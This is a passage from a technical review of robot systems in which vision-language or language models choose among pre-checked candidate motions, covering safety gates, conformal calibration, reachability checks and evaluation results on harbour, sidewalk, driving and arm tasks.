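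Refinement also fits poorly with a pre-checked list because each round produces new arrows that haven't been checked. Suppose a tree stands straight ahead, and the VLM picks one arrow that passes it 20 degrees to the left and another 20 degrees to the right. The new distribution is centred on 0 degrees, so the next arrows cluster around the direction of the tree. Using both refinement and a gate would mean running the gate on every new batch and making another VLM call each round.

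Later designs kept the numbered picture but replaced the random arrows. Song and colleagues used their lidar-based generator instead, and Peng and colleagues used S2E. In both designs, the VLM chooses once from each list, with no refinement.

Another problem with PIVOT was that the VLM sometimes reasoned sensibly and then named the wrong arrow. Peng and colleagues try to prevent this by printing each number on a background of the same colour as its line. If a label has to move to stay readable, a thin line connects it to the endpoint.

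Their handling of wrong numbers is riskier. The labels are the planner's own numbers, so a picture might show 9, 18, 30, 42 and 49. If the VLM answers 3, which isn't among them, the software first treats it as a row number in the accompanying table, counting from 0, and takes the fourth entry. That may be a path the VLM had just rejected. The robot uses its fallback only if this also fails, though stopping at once would be safer.

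### Rankings and comparisons

A designer can also ask the model to rank the options or to compare two at a time. In *C2Nav*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) built a navigation system around such questions. They ask the VLM three kinds of question as a simulated robot follows written directions through a building.

To choose a direction, the software prepares three camera views and uses a depth camera and the collision state to remove any without enough free space. The VLM ranks the remaining views. The robot turns toward the highest-ranked view and moves a short distance, and then the software queries the VLM again. Unlike most of the lists above, this list has passed an explicit check before the model receives it.

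To track progress, the VLM compares two steps of the directions and picks the one that better fits the current scene. The robot moves on to the next step only after the VLM picks it several times in a row.

To decide whether to stop, the VLM compares the current view with one from earlier on the route and picks the one that better matches the described destination. The software can swap the order of the two images and repeat the comparison. If the VLM picks a different image the second time, the robot doesn't stop.

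Signal-detection theory, a model of how observers make judgements from noisy evidence, supports asking for a comparison instead of a yes or no. An observer who must say yes or no needs a threshold c for how much evidence is enough. That observer recognises a true arrival with probability Φ(d′ − c), where d′ measures how well the evidence separates arrivals from other places and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An observer who only has to say which of two views is the destination is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), which does not depend on c.

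With d′ = 1.5, the yes-or-no observer recognises 84% of arrivals if the threshold c is 0.5 but only 31% if it is 2. The lower threshold also accepts 31% of the wrong places, compared with 2% for the higher one. The comparing observer is right 86% of the time in either case. Zheng and colleagues use this as motivation and don't assume that VLMs behave like the observer in the theory.

They tested the idea by changing one question at a time, on 100 routes with an 8-billion-parameter VLM. The full system completed 31% of the routes. When they asked the VLM outright whether it had arrived, it completed 21%. When they asked directly about progress, it completed 28%, three routes fewer than the full system, which could easily be chance.

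The biggest drop, to 12%, came from having the VLM name a direction instead of ranking the views. Removing the view-choosing part altogether gave about the same result, 14%. But having the VLM name a direction also took away the list, so this test doesn't separate the benefit of comparing options from the benefit of having them.

A stronger model, GPT-5.5, raised C2Nav's success rate to 44%. On the same routes, another system, AgenticNav, reached 55% with GPT-5.5 by letting the model pick target points in the image and request depth measurements. The two systems differ in many other ways, but given this result, it is hard to argue that narrower questions are always better. All these tests were in simulation, and Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how long the repeated questions take.

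### Asking a person when several options remain

C2Nav declines to stop when two answers disagree, but nobody knows how often that rule lets a mistake through. KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), lets the designer choose the error rate in advance.

They began by noting that scoring whole descriptions by likelihood tends to give longer ones lower scores. This is because a description's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces. If every piece has a probability of 0.8, a description with four pieces scores 0.41 and one with eight scores 0.17, regardless of how sensible either is.

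KnowNo uses a multiple-choice question instead. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability for each one-letter answer.

A language model can be confidently wrong, so these probabilities can't be taken at face value. Ren and colleagues correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. First they collect N scenarios in which a person has marked the right answer. For each one they compute κ = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. They sort these values and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest, where ε is the error rate they will accept. Call it q̂. In a new scenario x, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. If y is the right answer and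 C(x) is the set of options kept, then

P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are nine past scenarios and the designer accepts an error rate of 20%. The model gave the right answers these probabilities: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The threshold is the eighth-smallest κ, because (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8. That κ is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

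Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and less than 0.10 to each of the other options. Two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl. If the model had given 0.82 to the plastic bowl, the robot would have gone ahead.

The guarantee holds because the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones, so its κ is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions when the ten values are sorted. In eight of those positions, the right answer passes the threshold. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model makes the robot ask more often.

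The main assumption is that old and new scenarios are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee of 80% coverage in a workshop. The 80% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With only nine scenarios, about one set in a hundred would give a true coverage below 46%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 scenarios and adjusted the threshold so that 99% of calibration sets would reach the target.

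The robot will complete its task at the promised rate only if the person also answers faithfully, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. When a task takes several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

In the kitchen test, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it would have been right 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot needed help in 86% of trials.

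The same calculation could run on a list of checked trajectories, with the robot stopping when there is no time to ask a question. But trajectories are often near-duplicates. If five trajectories pass a pedestrian on the left and split a probability of 0.90 equally, each gets 0.18 and none reaches a threshold of 0.30. Calibrating on such lists would lower the threshold, but then all five would meet it, and the robot would stop because five options remained, even though they were equally good. Grouping similar trajectories before asking for a choice would help.

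The calibration data would be harder to get. The harbour vessel would need a few hundred labelled alerts from the same mix of situations it will meet in service, but its designers want the VLM for hazards that nobody has listed.

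## What does the restriction guarantee, and on what assumptions?

A list of pre-checked motions can support a guarantee that requires no data about the model, whereas KnowNo's guarantee requires hundreds of labelled scenarios that resemble the robot's future work. If the checks are good enough, the robot avoids collisions even if the model always picks the worst motion on the list. The proof is short, but its assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

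### The argument

The robot needs a fallback that it can start at any moment, such as braking and then standing still. Let F be the set of failure states, such as those in which the robot touches something. A state is recoverable if starting the fallback there keeps the robot out of F indefinitely. Let S be the set of recoverable states.

Suppose the robot commits to each chosen candidate for a time T and then chooses again. The gate passes a candidate only if

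1. the robot stays out of F throughout the time T, and
2. the robot is in S at the end of it.

The fallback is also always on the list. Under these conditions, a robot that starts in S never enters F, whatever the selector picks.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at some decision. If the selector picks a candidate that passed the gate, the robot stays safe until the next decision and is in a recoverable state when it gets there. If the selector picks the fallback, or gives no usable answer and the software starts the fallback itself, the robot stays safe by the definition of S. It is still in a recoverable state after time T, because the rest of the fallback motion is also safe. The same reasoning then applies to every later decision.

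The proof doesn't depend on how the selector works, so the selector could be a VLM, a random number generator or a model under an attacker's control. But the check must still hold when the robot starts the motion. If a VLM takes two seconds to answer, checking the list before the query isn't enough, and the software has to check the chosen candidate again.

Engineers used this reasoning long before VLMs. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) proves by the same induction that vehicles crossing an intersection can always brake without colliding. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) applies the idea to a system that advises pilots when two aircraft come too close. A pilot can safely follow an advisory for a limited time if a follow-up advisory exists that is safe indefinitely.

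### Safe motions that lead to dead ends

A gate that checks only whether the candidate itself is free of collisions isn't enough. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) shows why with the example of a robot driving straight at a wall. At speed v, with a maximum braking rate b, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If it is closer than that, it can no longer avoid a collision, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet.

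Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. The wall is 1.8 metres ahead, and one candidate trajectory continues at the same speed for half a second. The robot would travel 1 metre without touching anything, so the simpler gate passes this candidate. But the robot would then be 0.8 metres from the wall, and every option on the next list, including "stop", would end in a collision. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

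Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. According to the definition in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), it is a state from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. The second condition on the gate keeps the robot out of such states. For a robot that brakes in a straight line, the gate has to find free space of length

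d = v·T + v²/(2b)

In the example, this is 1 metre for the half-second of committed motion and 1 metre for braking, so 2 metres in total. The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Situation | Committed motion | Braking | Free space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², commits to 0.5 s | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Same, but commits to 4 s | 8 m | 1 m | 9 m |
| Same as the first row, but at 4 m/s | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m |
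| Same as the first row, but brakes at 1 m/s² | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |

The second row shows why it helps to plan several seconds ahead but commit to only a fraction of the plan. The last row might describe a wet surface. If the gate assumes dry ground and clears only 2 metres, the robot is still moving at 1.4 m/s at the end of the cleared space.

A practical way to meet the second condition is to attach a stopping manoeuvre to every candidate and check both. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each part of a car's software that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory. A separate program checks that this trajectory avoids everywhere other road users might be, on worst-case assumptions. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), if no new plan passes, the car continues with the fail-safe part of its previous plan, which the software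 has already checked.

Whether a state is a dead end depends on the fallback. If the only fallback is to brake in a straight line, a robot can be in a dead end even though swerving would save it. The same problem arises when the fallback is a learned policy that hasn't learned the maneuver the robot needs.

The harbour vessel comes fairly close to meeting the second condition in calm, empty water, because at 1 knot it can stop within a short distance and hold its position. Its gate is weaker on the first condition because the margins are too small near the bow. The sidewalk robot's planner learned to avoid obstacles, but no separate gate ensures either condition, and human operators sometimes had to take over during its field trial.

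### How gate errors add up

Real gates make mistakes. Suppose a list has 15 candidates, and each has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe even though it passed the gate. If the selector's choice has nothing to do with these errors, it picks an unsafe candidate 0.1% of the time. A worst-case selector picks an unsafe candidate whenever there is one on the list. The probability of that is at most

15 × 0.1% = 1.5%

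This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, the exact figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.49%. With 64 candidates, the bound rises to 6.4%. A longer list therefore improves coverage but weakens the worst-case bound. Keeping the bound at 0.1% with 15 candidates requires a gate with one-fifteenth the error rate.

If all the errors have the same cause, such as dirt on the lens, the list tends to be either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and its length matters little. Related mistakes by the gate and the selector are worse. For example, if a depth sensor doesn't register a glass door, the gate passes the candidate that goes through it. A VLM that also misses the glass may well choose that candidate because it looks like the most direct route. The chance of an unsafe choice is then much higher than 0.1%, even without anyone trying to cause a crash.

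These are also probabilities per decision. A robot that chooses every half-second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% means about seven unsafe choices an hour. Many wouldn't end in a collision, because the gate checks again half a second later. Still, 0.1% would be far too high for such a robot, though it might be tolerable for the harbour vessel, which chooses once per alert.

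A second check after the choice helps a lot, and it can be slower and more thorough because it covers only one motion. If it misses 1% of the unsafe candidates that passed the gate, and its errors are independent of the gate's, the worst-case bound falls from 1.5% to 0.015%. The errors would probably not be independent if both checks used the same camera image.

### Ranking candidates behind a shield

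Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, select actions with a learned score and state precisely what that score can affect. In their system, a VLA, a planner or a skill library proposes 8 or 16 action chunks. A learned model predicts how far each chunk would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision, and the software combines these predictions into a cost. Separately, a gate called a shield applies eight fixed tests to each chunk, including whether the motion is free of collisions throughout, whether it stays within the joint limits, and whether the robot could still brake safely at the end of the part it is about to execute. The robot executes the lowest-cost chunk that passes all eight tests.

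Their Proposition 1 is that the executed candidate satisfies the shield whatever the model has learned. This follows from the selection rule, because the learned cost can only change the order of the candidates that pass. A large penalty for predicted collisions would not give the same guarantee. A badly calibrated model could predict almost no risk for a motion that ends in a crash, and SayCan's score has this weakness.

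The proposition guarantees only that the robot satisfies the shield's tests. Zhong and colleagues warn that it is "not a certificate of physical safety". The tests are meaningful only if the shield's model of the robot is conservative and the space shown as free on the map is actually free.

They ran the system in simulation on LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of long tasks for a robot arm, with 600 episodes for each configuration:

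| Configuration | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no shield | 18% | 54% |
| First proposal, with shield | 4% | 55% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 9% | 59% |
| Learned ranking, with shield | 3% | 62% |
| Random choice, with shield | 7% | 31% |

If the conditions of the induction argument had held, every configuration with a shield would have had no collisions. Choosing at random comes closest to testing the claim that the selector doesn't matter. It led to far fewer collisions than the unshielded proposals, but more than the other two shielded configurations. The difference between 7% and 4%, or about 42 episodes against 24, is unlikely to be due to chance. When the gate is imperfect, the choice still affects safety, as the calculation with 15 candidates suggests.

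Without any learned ranking, the shield also raised the share of episodes in which the arm got stuck from 12% to 17%. The random selector got stuck in 22% of episodes. The induction argument doesn't guarantee that the robot will get anything done, since it also holds for a robot that always chooses "stop".

### SanDRA, a language model with a formal check

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, put the gate after the choice. Their system drives a simulated car and uses reachability analysis, which works out all the states a vehicle could get into over the next few seconds. One decision goes as follows:

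1. Software describes the scene in words, including the road, the car's own motion, and the positions and speeds of other vehicles.
2. A language model ranks its three best combinations of a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) and a lane action (stay, move left or move right). There are 12 possible combinations.
3. Software translates each combination into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.
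4. Starting with the highest-ranked combination, reachability analysis computes which states the car could be in at each time step if it obeys the formula and avoids the predicted positions of other vehicles. If no states remain at some step, the software rejects the combination and tries the next one.
5. If all three fail, or the language model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe plan that other software computes in parallel.

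The formulas are short. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", accelerating in the current lane becomes

G(a > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in current lane)

and stopping becomes F G(standstill), which means that the car eventually comes to a standstill and stays there. The designers can add traffic rules in the same language. One of them, based on German law, requires a car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead of more than

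d = v²/(2b) − v₀²/(2b₀) + v·t

where v and b are the car's speed and braking rate, v₀ and b₀ are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's reaction time. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, the car brakes at 6 m/s², the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.4 seconds, the car must stay more than 21.3 metres behind.

In one test scene, the car was approaching a traffic light at 7.7 m/s, and a user had told it to "drive faster". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked accelerating into the right lane first, moving right at a steady speed second, and slowing down in the current lane third. The first option failed because the vehicle ahead was in the way, leaving no reachable states after 2.4 seconds. The second also failed, but the third passed. When Lin and colleagues added traffic rules, the third failed as well, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe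 distance without braking sharply. The car therefore followed the fail-safe plan and stopped.

They also tested the system on 800 scenes from recordings of city traffic. In 99.8% of them, on average, at least one of the language model's three suggestions passed the check. This measure, safe@3, is lenient. For most types of action, the first suggestion alone passed in roughly 85% to 92% of scenes, and if three suggestions each had an independent 90% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99.9% of the time. The software also used the other vehicles' recorded movements as its predictions, so those predictions had no error.

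The model's first choice often differed from what the human driver had done. In scenes where the driver stayed in lane (more than 98% of the total), the two matched 40.4% of the time. A program that always answered "keep speed and stay in lane" would have matched the driver in more than half of all scenes. When the driver moved to the right lane, the model's first choice never matched, though the recordings contain only a few such cases. Further training on motorway recordings raised the match rate considerably and brought the share of first choices that passed the check above 99%. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since several actions can be reasonable in the same scene, but these results give little reason to think that the untrained model drove well.

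The most informative test is a motorway simulation in which the system's choices affected what happened next. Lin and colleagues compared their system with DiLu, a driving system that also uses a language model but has no formal check. They ran each version 30 times in each of three traffic settings. In the table, "likely movements" means the software predicted one path for each other vehicle, and "possible movements" means it allowed for everything each vehicle might do within assumed limits.

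| Version | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic | Time steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% | 53% | 77% | none |
| SanDRA, likely movements | 83% | 73% | 83% | 7% |
| SanDRA, likely movements and traffic rules | 100% | 97% | 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, possible movements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% |

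The percentages for the three settings are the shares of runs without a collision. With "possible movements", SanDRA had no collisions, with or without traffic rules. That is a good result, but each run covered only six seconds, so the 90 runs of each version add up to nine minutes of driving. Adding traffic rules to that version shortened the distance travelled by 16% to 25%, mostly because many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so the car had to brake first.

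The check took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds for a small Qwen3 model running on the researchers' own computer. Since the simulated car made five decisions a second, the simulation must have paused while GPT-4o answered. Lin and colleagues found that checking all 12 combinations took less time than waiting for the language model. A designer could therefore check them all first and offer the model only those that pass, which would make SanDRA a selector with a pre-checked list. The software would still need to repeat the check when the answer arrived, because the traffic would have moved.

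### What an empty reachable set proves

The check used by Lin and colleagues can prove only that an action is impossible to carry out safely, although they describe the actions that pass it as "provably safe".

Let Rₖ* be the exact set of states that the real car could reach at time step k while obeying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. The software generally cannot compute this set, so it computes a larger set Rₖ that contains it. If Rₖ is empty, Rₖ* is empty too, so there is no safe way to carry out the action and the software is right to reject it. If Rₖ is not empty, Rₖ* may still be empty, because the approximation may have added every state in Rₖ.

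This could easily happen with Lin and colleagues' model of the car. It treats the car as a point that can immediately accelerate in any direction, at up to 4 m/s² sideways. In 0.8 seconds, such a point can move 1.28 metres to the side. A real car has to turn its wheels first, and if that takes 0.3 seconds, it moves only 0.5 metres in the same time. Suppose the car has to move 1 metre sideways in those 0.8 seconds to miss a stationary vehicle. The reachable set isn't empty, so the action passes, but the real car can't move far enough in time.

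To satisfy the induction argument, the software has to find an actual trajectory, check it with an accurate model of the car, and check that a fail-safe plan exists from the point where the car will next choose an action. SanDRA can do some of this by passing the reachable sets to a planner that searches them for a trajectory, as it did in the traffic-light scene. If the planner finds none, the car still has its fail-safe plan. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier inductive proof by Pek and Althoff that such a plan is always available. The reachable sets are mainly useful for ruling out actions quickly.

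In the motorway simulation, however, the chosen action went to the simulator's built-in controls, and a hard-braking command replaced the fail-safe plans. The proof therefore doesn't explain the collision-free runs, which are experimental evidence that the system works.

### When other people do something unexpected

The motorway results also suggest how much the guarantee depends on predicting other vehicles correctly. Without traffic rules, the SanDRA version that assumed each vehicle would take its most likely path avoided collisions in 80% of runs overall, while the version that allowed for all possible movements avoided them in every run. The first version also checked 3 seconds ahead and the second only 1.6 seconds, so the predictions may not explain the whole difference. The set of possible movements also depends on assumptions, such as a maximum acceleration of 12 m/s² for other vehicles.

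*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that keep a safe plan in reserve and points out that many of them assume other drivers follow traffic rules. If someone breaks the rules, the emergency manoeuvre may itself cause a collision. For instance, a car that brakes hard because of a false alarm can be hit by a driver following too closely.

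New information can invalidate the guarantee even when everyone behaves normally. The induction argument assumes that a state recoverable at one decision is still recoverable at the next. Derajić notes that this reasoning fails when the constraints depend on what the robot observes, because each observation can change which states count as safe. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into space that the software had treated as empty, the robot may no longer be able to stop in time.

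One remedy is to assume that someone may be standing just out of sight. If the robot can see only 1.5 metres ahead at the corner of the van, its stopping distance must be no more than 1.5 metres. With the same brakes and half-second commitment as before, that means 0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 1.5, so the robot has to slow from 2 m/s to about 1.6 m/s. It must go slower still if the hidden person might be walking toward it.

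But a robot that allows for every movement a person might make may never move. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres after 1.5 seconds. On a sidewalk 3 metres wide, the gate would reject every path past that person. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and designers usually avoid it by assuming that people will behave somewhat predictably, which weakens the guarantee.

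### When stopping is dangerous

The argument works with any fallback that keeps the robot safe indefinitely, but stopping doesn't do that for many machines. An aeroplane needs a motion it can repeat, such as circling. For a car on a motorway, Lin and colleagues suggest switching to a cruise controller proven to keep a safe distance.

The right fallback can also change within a few seconds. For example, a delivery robot might need four seconds to cross a road. If the gate checks only half a second of motion followed by a stop, it may let the robot drive into the road and stop there. If being hit by a car counts as a failure, the robot can't recover from that position by stopping. The software should therefore check the whole crossing before the robot leaves the kerb. Once it is on the road, the fallback should usually be to continue to the other side, and "stop" shouldn't be on the model's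 list unless it passes the gate like any other candidate. Most of the systems described so far offer "stop" or "hold position" without checking it.

When no candidate trajectory passes the check, Zhong and colleagues have the robot try four things in order: stop, reverse to the last position where it had an acceptable option, generate more candidates, and call a human. Reversing would need its own check, because someone may have walked into the space behind the robot. Johansen and colleagues' ship instead takes the least hazardous option on its list, which gives up the guarantee.

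### Hazards that the gate can't recognise

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists six requirements for a safe trajectory, the first being that the vehicle has correctly perceived every object in the scene. A gate can't check this with the same sensor data it uses to find obstacles. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a transparent object that a depth sensor misses. They also mention a load that makes the robot take longer to stop, which even better sensors wouldn't reveal.

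A gate can also detect an object correctly but have no rule for what it means, as with the diver's flag. The set F contains no states such as "above a diver", so a path across the dive site can satisfy every condition in the proof. The list may therefore include a deadly candidate, and safety from this kind of hazard depends on the model's choice.

This limits the guarantee in exactly the situations where engineers want a foundation model. In their review, Zheng and colleagues find the same division across research on autonomous vehicles, where designers usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees but rely on tests for hazards that depend on meaning. An engineer who could write down the rule for a diver's flag could add it to the gate, and the guarantee would cover it. For hazards without a written rule, safety depends on how often the model chooses well.

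## How often does the model choose well?

Christensen and colleagues tested this by asking people which motions on the harbour vessel's list were acceptable. Peng and colleagues measured how far the chosen trajectory was from the one a human operator drove. In both tests, the best VLM did better on difficult scenes than simple rules or the planner's own score, but it was far from perfect.

### Forty harbour scenes

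Christensen and colleagues used 40 images from the ferry's camera, ten for each of four hazards: a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, while an image-editing model added the fires and signs. At least 11 people viewed each image with its numbered lines, marked every option they found acceptable, and picked one favourite. Holding position was also an option.

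An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the 11 raters marked it, meaning seven or more. To count as preferred, it also had to be the favourite of at least a quarter of the raters and have at least half as many votes as the top option. Up to three options per scene could qualify.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting, taking the majority of three answers each time. They also tested fixed rules that ignore what the scene means. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

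| Selector | Acceptable choice | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting (best model) | 68% (52–80%) | 48% (33–63%) |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60%) | 38% (24–53%) |
| Always take the line furthest to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% (5–26%) |
| Always take the line with the most clearance | 30% (18–45%) | 5% (1–17%) |

GPT-5 and holding position were tested on the same 40 scenes, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't settle whether GPT-5 chose better. GPT-5 made an acceptable choice in 27 scenes and holding position was acceptable in 18, a net gain of nine. If GPT-5 did better in nine scenes and worse in none, a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time. If it did better in 14 and worse in five, the figure would be about 6%. For preferred choices, the net gain is only four scenes, which could be chance even if GPT-5 did worse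 in none.

GPT-5 at its low setting was also the best of 21 candidates on these same scenes, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. Eight of the 21 made acceptable choices no more often than holding position would have. More reasoning didn't reliably improve the results. GPT-5 scored 60% at its minimal setting, 68% at low, 58% at medium and 55% at high, though with 40 scenes these differences may well be noise.

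The prompt's advice to hold position if uncertain could have made the models too cautious. Removing that advice barely changed GPT-5's scores at the low setting (70% acceptable and 45% preferred). A prompt that encouraged the model to move lowered the scores to 59% and 41%.

### Small flags and distant swimmers

The results vary a lot by hazard. This table gives the number of scenes, out of ten, in which each selector made an acceptable choice:

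| Hazard | GPT-5, low setting | Hold position | Furthest to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver's flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Sign | 8 | 7 | 1 |

More than half of GPT-5's net gain over holding position came from the scenes with diver's flags. But the starboard rule did slightly better on those scenes without using the flag's meaning, so GPT-5 may have gained simply by moving. The case for the VLM is that neither fixed rule worked across all four hazards. For example, the starboard rule was acceptable in only one of the ten sign scenes.

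Christensen and colleagues also scored the models' written descriptions. GPT-5 acted as the judge, comparing each description with a short one written by a person, and the score combined three parts:

awareness = 0.5 · hazard + 0.25 · implication + 0.25 · action

The first part covers whether the model identified the hazard, the second whether it explained the danger, and the third whether it recommended a sensible manoeuvre. GPT-5 had the best average, 0.87, at its medium and high settings. The judging was blind to which model had written each description, but the judge may still have given higher scores to text that resembled its own.

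Scores again varied widely depending on what was in the scene. Several models scored above 0.95 on fires, but the best score on diver's flags was 0.62. The lowest-scoring quarter of all replies included 64% of those about flags, 30% of those about people in the water, 12% of those about signs and 1% of those about fires. Models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy or clutter. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the diver's flag may be rare in training data, and that the edited fires and signs may have been easier to notice than real ones.

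These failures are relevant to the five live runs, which all used a diver's flag and GPT-5 at its medium setting. In the offline test, GPT-5 at that setting picked an acceptable path in five of the ten flag scenes and a preferred path in one.

### Why picking a path is harder than describing the hazard

GPT-4.1 shows the difference most clearly. Its descriptions scored 0.83, close to the best, but its choices scored exactly the same as holding position for each of the four hazards. It probably either output 0 almost every time or gave three answers that often disagreed, which also counts as 0.

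Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A description can earn partial credit, so "marker ahead, slow down and keep clear" may get half marks in a scene with a diver's flag even if the model fails to recognise that someone is underwater. In the lowest-scoring quarter of replies, the average score was 0.16 for identifying the hazard but 0.33 for the recommended action. The number the model chooses earns no partial credit, because it is either on the raters' list or not. The score of 0.87 and the rate of 68% are therefore on different scales and can't be meaningfully subtracted.

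The task itself is also harder. Suppose the model correctly decides to pass a buoy on the left with plenty of room. To turn this into a number, it has to

1. locate the buoy in the image,
2. work out which lines pass to its left,
3. judge which of them leaves enough room, allowing for perspective, and
4. read the label that belongs to that line.

A model that got each of four steps right 90% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 66% of the time. A description also needs less precision than a choice of line, since the same sentence may fit lines 4, 5 and 6 when only line 4 leaves enough room.

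Sometimes no trajectory on the list matches good advice. For example, all the harbour vessel's trajectories lead forward, so the model can't choose to back away from a fire. Human raters also disagree, and a single rater's favourite would have missed the consensus in some scenes, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

### Distance from a fire

Human ratings are an indirect measure of safety. For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues also marked the fire's position on the water and simulated each selector's choice at 1 knot. They measured how much the vessel's distance from the fire had changed after 10, 30 and 60 seconds. These are the averages, with the range across scenes in brackets:

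| Selector | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low setting | −0.3 m (−2.5 to 1.1) | 1.1 m (−0.9 to 8.0) | 3.5 m (−0.9 to 19.5) |
| Hold position | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Keep course | −4.0 m (−5.0 to −2.3) | −4.3 m (−6.6 to −2.3) | −4.3 m (−6.6 to −2.3) |
| Furthest to starboard | −2.6 m (−4.5 to −0.3) | −2.9 m (−6.7 to 3.5) | −2.9 m (−6.7 to 3.5) |

GPT-5 never took the vessel far toward the fire, which is the most reassuring result, but its choices were only modestly better than holding position. After 10 seconds the 5-metre ferry was on average slightly closer to the fire than if it had stayed put, probably because every line starts by going forward. After a minute it was on average 3.5 metres further away than if it had stayed put, but one scene with a gain of 19.5 metres accounts for more than half of that average. The other nine scenes had an average gain of about 1.7 metres.

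The simulation also assumed that the fire stayed in one place and that the vessel followed its path perfectly. The rules that steered toward the fire are a weak baseline, because the vessel's unused radar and lidar could have detected a burning boat as an obstacle.

### Did the sidewalk VLM close 30% of the gap, or 38%?

Peng and colleagues collected far more data, with about 3,000 snapshots from ordinary sidewalk routes and about 2,000 from a campus, where they favoured difficult situations such as junctions, pedestrians, and the edges of lawns. Each snapshot included the planner's 64 trajectories and the path a human operator drove, so they could compute the ADE of any choice.

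On the hard scenes, the planner's own top choice had an ADE of 1.64 metres. The best VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, brought this down to 1.16 metres, and the best-in-set candidate had an ADE of 0.39 metres. There are two ways to express the improvement:

reduction in error = (1.64 − 1.16) / 1.64 ≈ 29%

share of the gap closed = (1.64 − 1.16) / (1.64 − 0.39) ≈ 38%

Peng and colleagues report a 30% reduction in ADE, which is correct after rounding. They also write in their introduction that the VLM "closes 30% of this gap", but by their own numbers it closes 38%.

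The VLM's choices account for only part of the remaining 0.77 metres. The best-in-set candidate comes from all 64 trajectories, but the VLM chose from only the 18 with the highest planner scores. In some scenes, the best trajectory must not have been among those 18.

On routine scenes, the VLM did worse than the planner. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two snapshots in which the VLM gave nearly the same reasoning and picked trajectory 14 both times. At a junction, its choice ended 3.2 metres closer than the planner's to the end of the human's path, but on a straight stretch it ended 4.5 metres further away. The researchers conclude that a robot shouldn't let the VLM make every choice, and they combine its answer with the planner's scores.

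### Better routes or just faster ones?

The choice of VLM also matters a great deal. These are the results on the hard scenes, along with how much closer to the goal each selector's choice would take the robot:

| Selector | ADE | Progress toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.16 m | 6.16 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.20 m | 6.01 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.21 m | 6.20 m |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.47 m | 5.05 m |
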